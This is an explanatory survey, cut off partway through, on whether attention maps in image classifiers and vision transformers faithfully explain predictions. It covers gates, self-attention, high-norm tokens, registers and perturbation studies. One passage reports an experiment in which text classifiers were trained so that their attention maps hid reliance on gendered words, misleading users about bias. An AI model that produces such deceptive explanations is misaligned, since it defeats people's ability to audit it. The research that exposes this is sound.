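# Attention maps from image classifiers as explanations, and the effect of building in rotation and reflection symmetry

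## What attention maps are and what trusting them means

An attention map is a grid of weights that a neural network computes while it processes an image. Each weight sets how much one region of the image contributes to a later step of the computation. Because the grid has the same layout as the image, developers can enlarge it, colour it and lay it over the image. Many show users the result as a picture of what the network relied on, but researchers disagree about whether it shows this. Jain and Wallace began the dispute in 2019 with *Attention is not Explanation*, which was about text classifiers, but the same question arises for images.

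In fetal ultrasound screening, a sonographer moves a probe until the screen shows one of several standard views, such as the brain, the kidneys or the femur. *Attention Gated Networks* (Schlemper, Oktay and colleagues, 2018) presents a classifier that names the view. Given a frame of the femur, it returns the label "femur" and an attention map with a bright area, both from the same computation. The label is very reliable. The smallest version of the network recognised 97.6% of the femur frames, and 97.5% of the frames it labelled "femur" were femurs.

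The bright area is harder to interpret. Using a larger version of the network, the researchers drew a box around it and compared that box with one drawn by human annotators. They measured overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The boxes overlapped well for kidneys, averaging 0.73, but the average for the femur was 0.31, and only 2% of the femur maps reached the usual threshold of 0.5. Schlemper and colleagues suggest that this is because parts of the femur are already visible in the frames just before the probe reaches the standard view, which are labelled "background". The region that separates "femur" from "background" may therefore differ from the region that contains the femur. This explanation is plausible, but overlap scores cannot confirm it.

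A user might conclude from this frame, label and map that the label depended on the bright region, that the network used the same evidence as a sonographer, or that the bright area would follow the bone if someone turned the image. Each of these claims needs separate evidence. The user can take for granted only that the network computed these weights and applied them, and even that means different things in different networks.

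### Attention gates

The ultrasound classifier is a convolutional network. It slides small learned filters over the image, and each layer produces a list of numbers, the features, for every location. Early layers work on a fine grid and respond to local detail. Later layers work on a coarser grid, where each location draws on a larger part of the image. An attention gate is a module that combines the two. For each location $i$ it takes the local features $x_i$ and the coarse features $g_i$ (after resampling the coarse grid to fit) and computes a single score:

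$$q_i=\psi^{\top}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_x^{\top}x_i+W_g^{\top}g_i+b\right)+c$$

Training sets the matrices $W_x$ and $W_g$, the vector $\psi$ and the offsets $b$ and $c$; ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A normalisation then turns the scores into weights $\alpha_i$, and the gate multiplies every feature at a location by that location's weight:

$$\hat{x}_i=\alpha_i x_i$$

The grid of $\alpha_i$ is the attention map. Training adjusts the gate's parameters so that the network predicts the correct labels. It uses no annotations of the femur's location, so the map is a by-product.

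One common normalisation is the softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}$$

If four locations have scores 3, 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 20.09, 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 31.19, gives softmax weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Softmax weights always sum to one, so raising one location's score lowers the weights of the others. If the third score rises from 1 to 4, the first location's weight falls from 0.64 to 0.24, although its score is still 3.

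Other normalisations turn the same scores into different maps. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-q})$, treats each location separately. Range normalisation subtracts the lowest score from every score and divides by the difference between the highest and lowest. Schlemper and colleagues also subtracted the lowest score in their ultrasound classifier, but divided by the sum of the shifted scores. They did this because softmax concentrated the weight on too few locations.

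| Score | Softmax | Sigmoid | Range | Lowest subtracted, divided by sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A location with a score of 0 keeps half the strength of its features under the sigmoid and loses them entirely under range normalisation. Range normalisation also stretches every map to the full scale, so scores of 1.03, 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00 would give the same weights as 3, 2, 1 and 0. The network applies those weights, so the contrast is not an artefact of the display, but a viewer cannot infer from it that the scores were far apart.

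The last layer of the ultrasound classifier receives both the gated features and an average of the coarsest features, which pass through no gate. In *Attention-gating for improved radio galaxy classification*, Bowles, Scaife and colleagues (2020) point out that such a network could in principle classify from the ungated features alone, and they removed that route from their own design. In a network that has this route, an attention map can accurately show the gate's weights and still have little to do with the label the network assigns.

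### Self-attention in vision transformers

A vision transformer computes its weights differently. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the image into square patches and turned each patch into a vector, or token. A 224 by 224 pixel image with 16-pixel patches gives a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 tokens. They added a learned position vector to each token and put one extra token, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The final classification step uses only the class token's last state, so information in the patches can affect the label only if it reaches that token.

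It does so through self-attention. From every token, a layer computes a query, a key and a value, each of them a vector of length $D_h$. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the layer computes

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right),\qquad \text{output}=AV$$

The softmax applies to each row of $A$ separately. Row $i$ holds the weights for token $i$'s weighted sum of all tokens' values. Suppose $D_h=4$ and the class token's query has dot products of 6, 4, 2 and 0 with the keys of four patches. Dividing by $\sqrt{4}=2$ gives 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the weights are those in the softmax column above (ignoring the weight the class token puts on itself).

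Each layer of a real network runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads. The smallest model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a single image produces 144 matrices of 197 by 197 entries, or about 5.6 million weights. The attention map that people usually show contains only 196 numbers. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the class token's weights on the patches in the final layer, averaged over the heads.

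Other figures captioned "attention map" can show quite different quantities. Dosovitskiy and colleagues drew their maps with attention rollout, which averages the attention weights across heads and then multiplies the matrices of all the layers together. For transformers with no class token, Baxevanakis and colleagues averaged the weights that each patch receives from all the others.

### Saliency maps

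Saliency maps look much like attention maps, but they are computed after the fact, and the network does not use them to produce its answer. A network with attention, by contrast, cannot run as designed without its attention weights. Grad-CAM, a widely used saliency method, starts from the score of a chosen class and measures how strongly that score responds to each feature channel in a late convolutional layer. It then adds up the channels, weighted by those responses, and keeps the positive part.

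Saliency maps of this kind are also specific to a class. For the same image, Grad-CAM gives one map for "femur" and another for "kidneys". The attention maps described above are the same for both classes, because the network computes them before it has any class scores.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, make the same distinction between models with attention in their architecture and methods applied to a finished model. Many applied papers, however, call a Grad-CAM heatmap an attention map, and Bowles and colleagues label the output of their gate an "attention map (saliency map)". Below, "attention map" means weights inside the computation, and "saliency map" means a heatmap produced afterwards.

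### Faithful, plausible, consistent

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process, and its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. An attention map is faithful if it gives high weight to the regions the prediction depended on, and plausible if it highlights what a person expected to see. The femur map may be perfectly faithful even though it is not very plausible to a viewer who expects the whole bone to be highlighted.

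Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about the opposite combination, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. They suggest that this may be the worst case, since people may act on the explanation, sometimes with legal consequences. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a review of the dispute by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), describes an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues produced such explanations on purpose. They trained text classifiers on data with a gender bias and penalized attention to words such as pronouns. The classifiers still used the pronouns, but the pronouns disappeared from the attention maps, and users wrongly took the models to be unbiased. The experiment concerns text, and the penalty was deliberate, so it does not show how often this happens by accident. It does show that people can inspect an attention map for a problem and miss it because the map hides it.

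An image model's attention map can look right even when there is no classification to explain. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained vision transformers without any labels, and the class token's attention weights in the last layer still picked out the objects in the pictures. Their figures did much to popularise attention maps of this kind. But a map that highlights the bird in a photograph is poor evidence that a classifier used the bird to name the species, because the weights can concentrate on the bird even in a model that was never trained to identify species.

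Maps can also look wrong because of how the model computes. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that some transformers produce a few tokens with unusually large values, mostly in dull background areas, and use them for internal computation. These tokens cause bright spots in the attention maps on empty sky or a bare wall. Such a spot may correctly show that the class token drew on the token at that position, but a viewer would be wrong to conclude from it that the sky mattered, because by the last layer that token may carry information about the entire image.

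Darcet and colleagues trained networks with extra tokens, called registers, to take over this role, and the maps became smoother. Jiang and Dravid (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the large values to a small set of neurons and got a similar effect without retraining by moving those values into one additional token. Part of the improvement may come from leaving the registers out of the map. The class token can still put weight on a register, but the map doesn't show that weight because a register has no place in the grid of patches. Large values also don't explain every bright spot, since Baxevanakis and colleagues found bright spots in the attention maps of one large model at positions where the tokens had no unusually large values.

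Consistency is a separate property, which a map has if it turns with the image. Crabbé and van der Schaar show a case where a saliency map is inconsistent. Their classifier gave a picture of a T-shirt and a transformed copy exactly the same probability of being a T-shirt, yet a method called Gradient SHAP produced clearly different explanations for the two. Since the model didn't distinguish between the pictures, at least one of the explanations must be misleading.

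A map can easily pass the test without being faithful to the network. For example, a program could ignore the network and present the image's brightness as the explanation. That map would turn exactly with the image, and it would look plausible for a bright object against a dark background. A map may also fail the test because it is faithful. In an ordinary vision transformer, a patch that moves from the top left corner to the bottom left receives a different position vector. The network may then base its prediction on something else, and a faithful map should show that change.

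### Rotations, reflections and what a network does with them

Defining "turns with the image" precisely requires the idea of a group. A group is a set of transformations in which performing one after another always gives a transformation in the set. It includes the transformation that does nothing, and each member has an inverse that undoes it. The four quarter turns of a square tile (0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees) form a group. Adding the four flips, across the horizontal axis, the vertical axis and the two diagonals, gives a group of eight. All eight move each pixel of a square image exactly onto a pixel position. A 45-degree turn does not, so software has to interpolate between pixels.

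Write $g\cdot x$ for the image $x$ after the transformation $g$. A classifier $f$ is invariant under a group if, for every $g$ in the group and every image $x$,

$$f(g\cdot x)=f(x)$$

Turn the photograph of a cat upside down, and the probability of "cat" stays the same. A network that computes a map $A$ is equivariant if

$$A(g\cdot x)=g\cdot A(x)$$

If you turn the photograph upside down, the highlighted area turns with it and stays on the cat. In general, the output may transform differently from the input, and *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023) treats invariance as the special case in which the output does not change. Which property is desirable depends on the output. For microscope images of tissue, *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) calls for an invariant output when classifying an image and an equivariant one when outlining a region.

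Invariance would be a defect in an attention map. For example, a map with rows (0.6, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.1) has its highest weight at the top left. Rotating the image a quarter turn anticlockwise moves the content at the top left to the bottom left. An equivariant network then computes the rows (0.2, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1), so the highest weight moves with the content. An invariant map would still have 0.6 at the top left, over a different part of the image.

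The name D8 refers to different groups in different papers. Mathematicians have two conventions for naming dihedral groups, which contain both rotations and reflections. The subscript counts either the rotations or all the elements. Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2025), in *Quick ViTs*, write D8 for the eight symmetries of a square and warn in a footnote that others call the same group D4. *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (2026) calls it D4. In Bowles, Allen and colleagues (2021), *E(2) Equivariant Self-Attention for Radio Astronomy*, which builds symmetry into a radio galaxy classifier, the number is the order of rotational symmetry, so D8 means eight rotations, 45 degrees apart, plus reflections. *GC-LIF* (2026) uses the same convention and gives the group's size as 16 elements.

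Below, $C_N$ denotes the group of $N$ equally spaced rotations, as in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* (Weiler and Cesa, 2019). The group $D_N$ adds $N$ reflections to those rotations, giving $2N$ elements in all.

| Work | Its name for the group | Rotations | Reflections | Name used below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordström and colleagues | D8 | 4 | 4 | $D_4$ |
| *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* | D4 | 4 | 4 | $D_4$ |
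| Bowles and colleagues (2021) | D8 | 8 | 8 | $D_8$ |
| *GC-LIF* | D8 | 8 | 8 | $D_8$ |

Some papers on convolutional networks use the names p4 and p4m instead, following *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016). These groups also contain shifts of the image; without them, p4 is $C_4$ and p4m is $D_4$.

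## What attention weights leave out of the computation

The network multiplies an attention weight by another quantity, adds the product to other quantities, and passes the sum through more layers before producing class scores. A large weight therefore does not necessarily have a large influence on the label. Most of the reasons are clear from the network's structure, without experiments.

### The vectors behind the weights

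In self-attention each weight multiplies a value vector, and some of these vectors are much longer than others. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the output of one attention head so that both factors are visible:

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)W^O$$

Token $j$ contributes the vector $\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)$ to the head's output for token $i$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $x_j$ is the state of token $j$ as it enters the layer, and $f$ combines the value transformation with the head's output matrix. The size of the contribution therefore depends on the length of $f(x_j)$ as well as on the weight. Suppose two patches have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and vectors $f(x_j)$ of length 1 and 5. Their contributions have lengths of 0.7 and 1.5, so the first patch contributes less than half as much as the second, even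 though its weight on the map is more than twice as large.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths in BERT, a text transformer, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the standard deviation of the lengths was on average 22% of their mean. In the most variable head, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT puts very large weights on the separator, a marker with no content that ends each passage, and that changing those weights hardly affects the predictions. This may be because the separator's vector tended to be shorter when its weight was larger (a rank correlation of −0.69), which kept the product small. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, so the vector lengths did not systematically offset the weights.

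Image models show signs of the same thing. Baxevanakis and colleagues examined the last layer of a large model from DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained on images without labels. On a few sample images, some tokens had unusually large keys but unusually small values. A token with a large key can attract a lot of attention weight, but if its value is small, that weight adds little to the output. They saw the same pattern in a small DINOv2 model, but not in two models from other families. Darcet and colleagues looked at OpenCLIP, whose image network learned to match pictures with captions, and saw bright background spots in the keys and queries but not in the values.

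Length alone is not enough either, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. In *Token Transformation Matters*, Wu, Duan and colleagues (2024) proposed a correction for vision transformers that also accounts for direction. They multiply each weight by the ratio of the token's length after the layer's transformation to its length before, and by a factor that is larger when the token keeps its direction. The second factor is a heuristic, because a classifier may respond to the component that the transformation added, in which case a token that changed direction would matter more.

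### What a patch token holds after several layers

A map from the last layer assigns each weight to a position in the image grid. The token there also contains information from other tokens, mixed in over many earlier layers, so the weight applies to that information too.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured this mixing in BERT. They calculated how strongly each token's state in each layer responded to small changes in each input word, as a share of its total response to all the input words. A token's own word accounted for a median of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth, and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. In the last two layers, about 30% of tokens responded more to some other word than to their own.

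Position is still informative despite these figures. The inputs averaged 58 tokens, so an equal split would have given each word less than 2%. Brunner and colleagues also recovered the original word from a token's final state 93% of the time, using only a linear transformation and a search for the nearest match. The original word can therefore be identifiable even when most of the token's content comes from other tokens.

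Shares measured on text may not carry over to images. Darcet and colleagues ran a partly comparable test on images, training a linear model to predict a DINOv2 token's grid position from its final state. For ordinary tokens, the model predicted the exact position 41.7% of the time and was off by 0.79 patches on average. Ordinary patch tokens therefore still carry their location, but this test does not measure how much of their other content is local. Attention rollout is meant to trace the mixing across layers, but it leaves out the value vectors.

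Convolutional networks mix information too. Late features draw on areas of the image larger than their own grid cells, so a gate that suppresses one cell does not necessarily suppress everything in the image under that cell.

### Routes around attention

A transformer layer adds the result of attention to what was already there. Following Wu and colleagues, with $E$ for the matrix of token states, $A_h$ for the attention matrix of head $h$ and $\tilde{E}_h$ for the transformed tokens, the attention step is

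$$E' = E+\sum_h A_h\tilde{E}_h$$

The term $E$ is the skip connection, which carries every token's previous state forward unchanged. A feed-forward layer, a small network that processes each token separately, then adds its own result. The attention map includes neither. If the class token's state has length 10 and attention adds a vector of length 1, the map shows only how the layer formed that added vector.

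Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, compared how much the patches and the skip connection contribute to the class token in the last layer of four DINOv2 models, which range from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. In the three smaller models, both contributed substantially, and the class token changed sharply in the last layer. In the largest model, "giant", the skip connection dominated, and the class token was already close to its final state one layer earlier. The usual last-layer attention map of that model therefore shows a small correction to a nearly finished representation. Attention in earlier layers helped to build that representation, possibly from patches that are dark in the last layer's map.

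### One map for every class

An attention map is the same whichever class the user asks about, so it cannot show that a patch raises the score of one class and lowers the score of another. In a simplified network, the score of class $c$ is a weighted sum in which each token $t$ adds $\alpha_t\,(w_c\cdot v_t)$, where $\alpha_t$ is its attention weight, $v_t$ is its value vector and $w_c$ is the classifier's readout vector for that class. If a patch has a weight of 0.6, and $w_c\cdot v_t$ is −1 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", the patch lowers the cat score by 0.6 and raises the dog score by 1.2, but it is equally bright in the explanations of both scores.

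Softmax weights are never negative, so they cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Gradient-weighted attention makes the map specific to a class by using the gradient of the class score, so the map no longer shows only the weights.

### Different weights with the same output

If three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3, attention weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The middle token is the brightest in the first map and the darkest in the second, but later layers receive the same output in both cases.

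Brunner and colleagues proved that when the input is long, many different sets of attention weights give the same output. If a head combines $n$ tokens with values of $d_v$ numbers each, a change to the weights leaves the output the same when it satisfies $d_v$ equations. One more equation keeps the sum of the weights at one, so there are at least $n-d_v-1$ independent directions of change whenever that number is positive. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions gives another valid set of weights. The smallest model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 197 tokens and 64 numbers per value, so each row of each head's attention matrix has at least 132 such directions.

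Brunner and colleagues proposed "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the weights that cannot affect the output. In the example with three tokens, both sets of weights reduce to about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. They still give an output of 2, but they sum to 0.86 rather than 1, and in other cases some of them are negative. In BERT, effective attention matched the raw weights for inputs shorter than 64 tokens and differed more as the inputs got longer. It also lacked the raw weights' peak on the separator in the middle layers. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) defines a variant that also gives a unique answer but keeps the weights a probability distribution.

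The proof treats the weights as free variables, but a network has to compute them from queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) accounts for this step and finds that, with softmax, the size of the key vectors strongly affects whether the output determines the weights. A real network may therefore be unable to produce some of the alternative maps.

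Even without that objection, the theorem is narrow. The network still computes one definite set of weights for a given image. The theorem undermines only the inference that the network would have given a different answer if the map had looked different.

### Attention compared with gradients and deletions

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, compared attention with other explanations mathematically. They studied a text classifier with one attention layer, no skip connections and a linear final layer $W_\ell$, which labels a text positive if its score is above zero. With a single head, the score is

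$$f=\sum_t \alpha_t W_\ell v_t$$

A gradient explanation measures how the score responds to a small change in a token's input vector $e_t$. For this network,

$$\nabla_{e_t}f=\alpha_t W_v^{\top}W_\ell^{\top}+\frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d}}\,W_\ell\Big(v_t-\sum_s\alpha_s v_s\Big)W_k^{\top}q$$

where $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce values and keys, $d$ is the length of a key and $q$ is the class token's query. The first term is there because changing the token changes its value. The second is there because changing the token also changes its key, which redistributes the weights. Both terms are proportional to $\alpha_t$, and this helps to explain why researchers often find some correlation between attention and gradients. Both also contain $W_\ell$, the layer that turns the result into a score, and attention weights carry no information about that layer.

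The other comparison was with LIME, a method that replaces random words with a placeholder and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. For long texts in which no word repeats, Lopardo and colleagues showed that the coefficient of the word at position $t$ is approximately

$$\frac{3}{2}\,W_\ell\left(\alpha_t v_t-\alpha_{h,t}v_{h,t}\right)$$

where $h$ marks the placeholder. LIME in effect compares what the word contributes with what the placeholder would contribute in the same position.

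The formulas imply that attention weights can be misleading. If $W_\ell v_t=0$, the final layer discards everything the token contributes, however large its weight. The token still has an indirect effect because its weight reduces the weights of other tokens, and the second term of the gradient includes this effect. In one of the paper's examples, the average attention weights ranked "popular" as the most important word in a text, but LIME and all the gradient methods did not.

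Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME give more useful insight than attention weights alone. Their case is good for the model they study, since both methods take the final layer into account. But the proofs cover only a single layer, and LIME's explanation depends on the choice of placeholder, a choice that reading the weights doesn't require.

### Stretching the scale

The scaling of a map can mislead even someone who knows all this. Suppose range normalisation, also called min-max normalisation, stretches weights between 0.50 and 0.51 over the full scale from 0 to 1, so that the picture runs from black to white. If the software stretched the map only for display, the network multiplied the features at the darkest location by 0.50 and those at the brightest by 0.51, a 2% difference that the picture exaggerates. If the gate stretches the weights before multiplying, it sets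 the features at the darkest location to zero and leaves those at the brightest unchanged. Both cases produce the same picture, so a viewer needs the code or a description of the method to know which one applies.

Unless all the scores are equal, a gate that normalises in this way deletes at least one location and passes at least one at full strength, even if the image contains only noise.

Stretching can hide weight as well as exaggerate differences. In a grid of 196 patches, one patch might have a weight of 0.10 while the rest lie between 0.003 and 0.005. After stretching, a patch with a weight of 0.005 has a brightness of 0.02. The picture looks black apart from one spot, although the dark patches together hold almost eight times as much weight as the bright one.

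### High-norm tokens and registers

In vision transformers, isolated bright spots of this kind often come from tokens with unusually long vectors, which Darcet and colleagues found and called "high-norm". They studied them mainly in the giant DINOv2 model, where most patch tokens had a final length below 100 and 2.37% exceeded the researchers' cutoff of 150. High-norm tokens emerged around layer 15 of 40 and only after the first third of training. Among six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had them.

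The high-norm tokens had lost much of their local information. A linear model predicted their position correctly 22.8% of the time, and its average error rose to 5.09 patches. They represented the whole image much better than ordinary tokens did. When the researchers trained a classifier to identify aircraft types from one randomly chosen token, it reached 79.1% accuracy with a high-norm token and 17.1% with an ordinary one. With the class token, accuracy was 87.3%.

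Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III (which learns from labels) with four register tokens, where the models could store this global information instead. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared, and in a separate test on DINOv2, a single register was enough to remove the visible spots. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, barely changed (from 84.3% to 84.8% for DINOv2). A method that finds objects from the model's features improved from 35.3% to 55.4% correct on one dataset with DINOv2, but got slightly worse with OpenCLIP.

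Jiang and Dravid produced a similar effect by editing trained models. In a base-sized OpenCLIP model, they used a norm cutoff of 75 and selected the ten neurons most active at the high-norm positions. In the large DINOv2 model, they used a cutoff of 150 and selected 45 neurons. For each neuron, they copied its highest activation to a token of their choice and set it to zero everywhere else. The large values moved to the chosen token, and the class token's attention moved there too.

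Removing the spots can make the model less accurate. When Jiang and Dravid switched off the OpenCLIP neurons without moving the large values elsewhere, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. Adding a fixed term to the attention calculation to imitate the effect of a register restored accuracy to 71.3%.

Another of their experiments used photographs of objects with misleading words written on top, which often cause CLIP, a model of the same type as OpenCLIP, to name the word instead of the object. Moving the large values onto the patches with writing cut the success rate of these attacks from 50.5% to 7.5%, about as much as covering the writing did. The content of those patches had almost stopped affecting the answer. If attention follows the large values in CLIP as it did in OpenCLIP, a map can be brightest on patches whose content hardly matters.

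Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the work of Darcet and colleagues on more models. They also found high-norm tokens in small and base-sized models, including a small DeiT-III and the base-sized OpenCLIP, whose token norms were more extreme than those in a much larger OpenCLIP model. The base-sized DINOv2 had no high-norm tokens. Some bright spots in attention maps, like those in the large DINOv2 model, have no matching high-norm token, so checking token norms is not enough to establish that a map is free of artefacts.

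In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) tested whether registers or high-norm patch tokens matter more to small DINOv2 models. They trained sparse autoencoders, which describe a token's state as a combination of a few active features. They then set the five most active features to zero at layer 8 and measured the change in the final patch representations using cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors agree in direction. Similarity fell by 48.17% when they altered registers and by 0.31% when they altered high-norm patch tokens.

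That contrast is less telling than it looks, because the studies define "high-norm" in different ways.

| Work | Model | Rule for calling a token high-norm |
|---|---|---|
| Darcet and colleagues | DINOv2, giant | Length above 150 |
| Jiang and Dravid | OpenCLIP, base | Length above 75 |
| Jiang and Dravid | DINOv2, large | Length above 150 |
| Baxevanakis and colleagues | Each model separately | Longest 2% of tokens |
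| Varma and colleagues | DINOv2, small | Longest 2.37% of tokens at layer 8 |

A percentage rule selects some tokens in every model, whether or not any of them stand out. Darcet and colleagues found no high-norm tokens in the small DINOv2 model, and Baxevanakis and colleagues also describe it as free of artefacts. The figure of 0.31% may therefore describe fairly ordinary tokens. The result for registers also calls for caution, because setting the five *least* active features to zero had almost the same effect, a fall of 47.05%. Varma and colleagues also tested replacing registers with their average values. Replacing one made almost no difference, but replacing two lowered the similarity by about half, so the network seems to depend on its registers as a group.

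### Whether a cleaner map is a more faithful one

None of these studies tested whether removing the spots makes the map explain the output better. Darcet and colleagues looked at token lengths, performance on other tasks and the appearance of the maps. Jiang and Dravid compared maps with human outlines of the objects, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. The overlap rose from 34.7% to 40.0% in OpenCLIP and from 38.3% to 38.9% in DINOv2. The DINOv2 model trained with registers scored 33.9%, below the model without them.

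Lappe and Giese came closer to a test of faithfulness. In a model with registers, the attention step in the last layer gives the class token

$$o=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{patches}}a_i v_i+\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{registers}}a_j v_j$$

and the attention map shows only the weights in the first sum. The researchers computed the output with each sum alone and compared it with the full output over thousands of photographs, asking whether the two placed the same images close together. In the small and base models, the patches alone reproduced the full arrangement almost perfectly. In the large and giant models they did not, and in the giant model the registers alone came closer. A classifier that had learned from the full outputs also did poorly when it received only the patch part of the two larger models.

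For one image, the giant model with registers produced a cleaner map than the version without them, but the cosine similarity between the patch part and the full output was −0.0092, so the two vectors were almost at right angles. Lappe and Giese say that not every image is this extreme. The share of attention that went to the registers varied widely in the giant model. For some images the class token attended mainly to patches, and for others it hardly attended to them at all. A map rescaled for display doesn't show how much of the weight the patches received, but its caption could state it.

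The comparison leaves out the skip connection, and it concerns the model's general representation of an image rather than its choice of label. Still, it does not support the idea that a cleaner map is more faithful. Darcet and colleagues introduced registers to deal with a problem they had seen only in the larger DINOv2 models, and the cleaned map fails the test in models of those sizes.

### The case for the weights

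Attention weights do have an advantage over explanations computed afterwards, because they are part of the forward pass, the calculation that produces the answer. Reading them requires no approximation and no choice of what to substitute for a missing word or region. Where patches dominate the output, as in the small and base DINOv2 models, the final layer's weights describe an important step in the computation. In the measurements on BERT, the weights were also less misleading for ordinary words than for separators, because the lengths of the ordinary words' vectors did not systematically cancel the weights.

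Low weights are often better evidence of a token's contribution than high ones. If a token has a weight of zero in some head, nothing from it passes through that head in that layer. A weight close to zero keeps the contribution small unless the token's vector is very long. A high weight allows a large contribution but does not guarantee one. In a transformer, even a patch with a weight of zero in the last layer may have had its effect earlier, through other tokens or the skip connection.

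An attention gate can block most of these ways around the attention weights if it is the only route to the classifier, as in the radio galaxy network of Bowles, Scaife and colleagues. When such a gate gives a location a weight of exactly zero, the classifier receives none of the features at that location. A dark area in the ultrasound network's attention map doesn't show this, because features can also reach that network's classifier by an ungated route.

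Attention weights apply to features, not pixels. A dark location on the map has a low weight, but the features at a bright location next to it may draw on the same part of the image, and the coarse features that helped to set the weights cover larger areas still. The map also leaves out the size of the features. If one location has a weight of 1.0 and a feature vector of length 1, and another has a weight of 0.2 and a feature vector of length 10, the classifier receives a vector twice as long from the darker location. The classifier may then ignore either vector.

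## Experiments that change the attention map and watch the prediction

The structure of a network shows how an attention map could mislead, but not how often it does. One way to find out is to change the attention weights in a trained network, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the prediction changes. The dispute over such experiments began with recurrent networks that read text, not with image classifiers. A recurrent network reads a text word by word and updates an internal state, so its state at one word also holds information about other words. The networks in the dispute were mostly bidirectional LSTMs, which read in both directions. An attention layer then passes a weighted sum of the states to a classifier.

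### Different weights, same answer

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should change the prediction. They tested both ideas on film reviews, news articles, hospital discharge summaries, question answering, and sentence pairs where the network decides whether one sentence follows from the other.

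For the first test, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by gradient (calculated with the attention weights held fixed). They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ was 0.37 for long film reviews. For newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Rankings based on the effect of deleting words one at a time agreed about as weakly with the attention rankings, but generally agreed better with the gradient rankings.

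A simpler network, which processes each word separately before the attention layer, did much better, with a τ of about 0.65 on the film reviews. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the recurrent layer, which mixes the words before attention weights them. Jain and Wallace accept that gradients and deletions are not the ground truth, and that a long tail of irrelevant words may add noise to τ.

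The second test changed the weights themselves. Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. It was often small, even when the original map had put most of its weight on a few words. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

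$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha,\alpha')=\frac12\sum_i\alpha_i\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{m_i}+\frac12\sum_i\alpha'_i\ln\frac{\alpha'_i}{m_i},\qquad m_i=\frac{\alpha_i+\alpha'_i}{2}$$

which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights that do not overlap at all. For the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) it is only 0.09. Many of the searches ended close to 0.69. In one negative film review, the original map pointed to "waste" and the alternative to "was", and the output was 0.01 both times.

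Patients the network classified as diabetic were an exception, because changing the weights did change the prediction for them. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in the discharge summary reveal the diagnosis, so the network needs to give those words weight.

### Removing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the importance of the states entering the attention layer, regardless of how those states relate to the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and reran the final classifier. Their models sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of film, Amazon and Yelp reviews.

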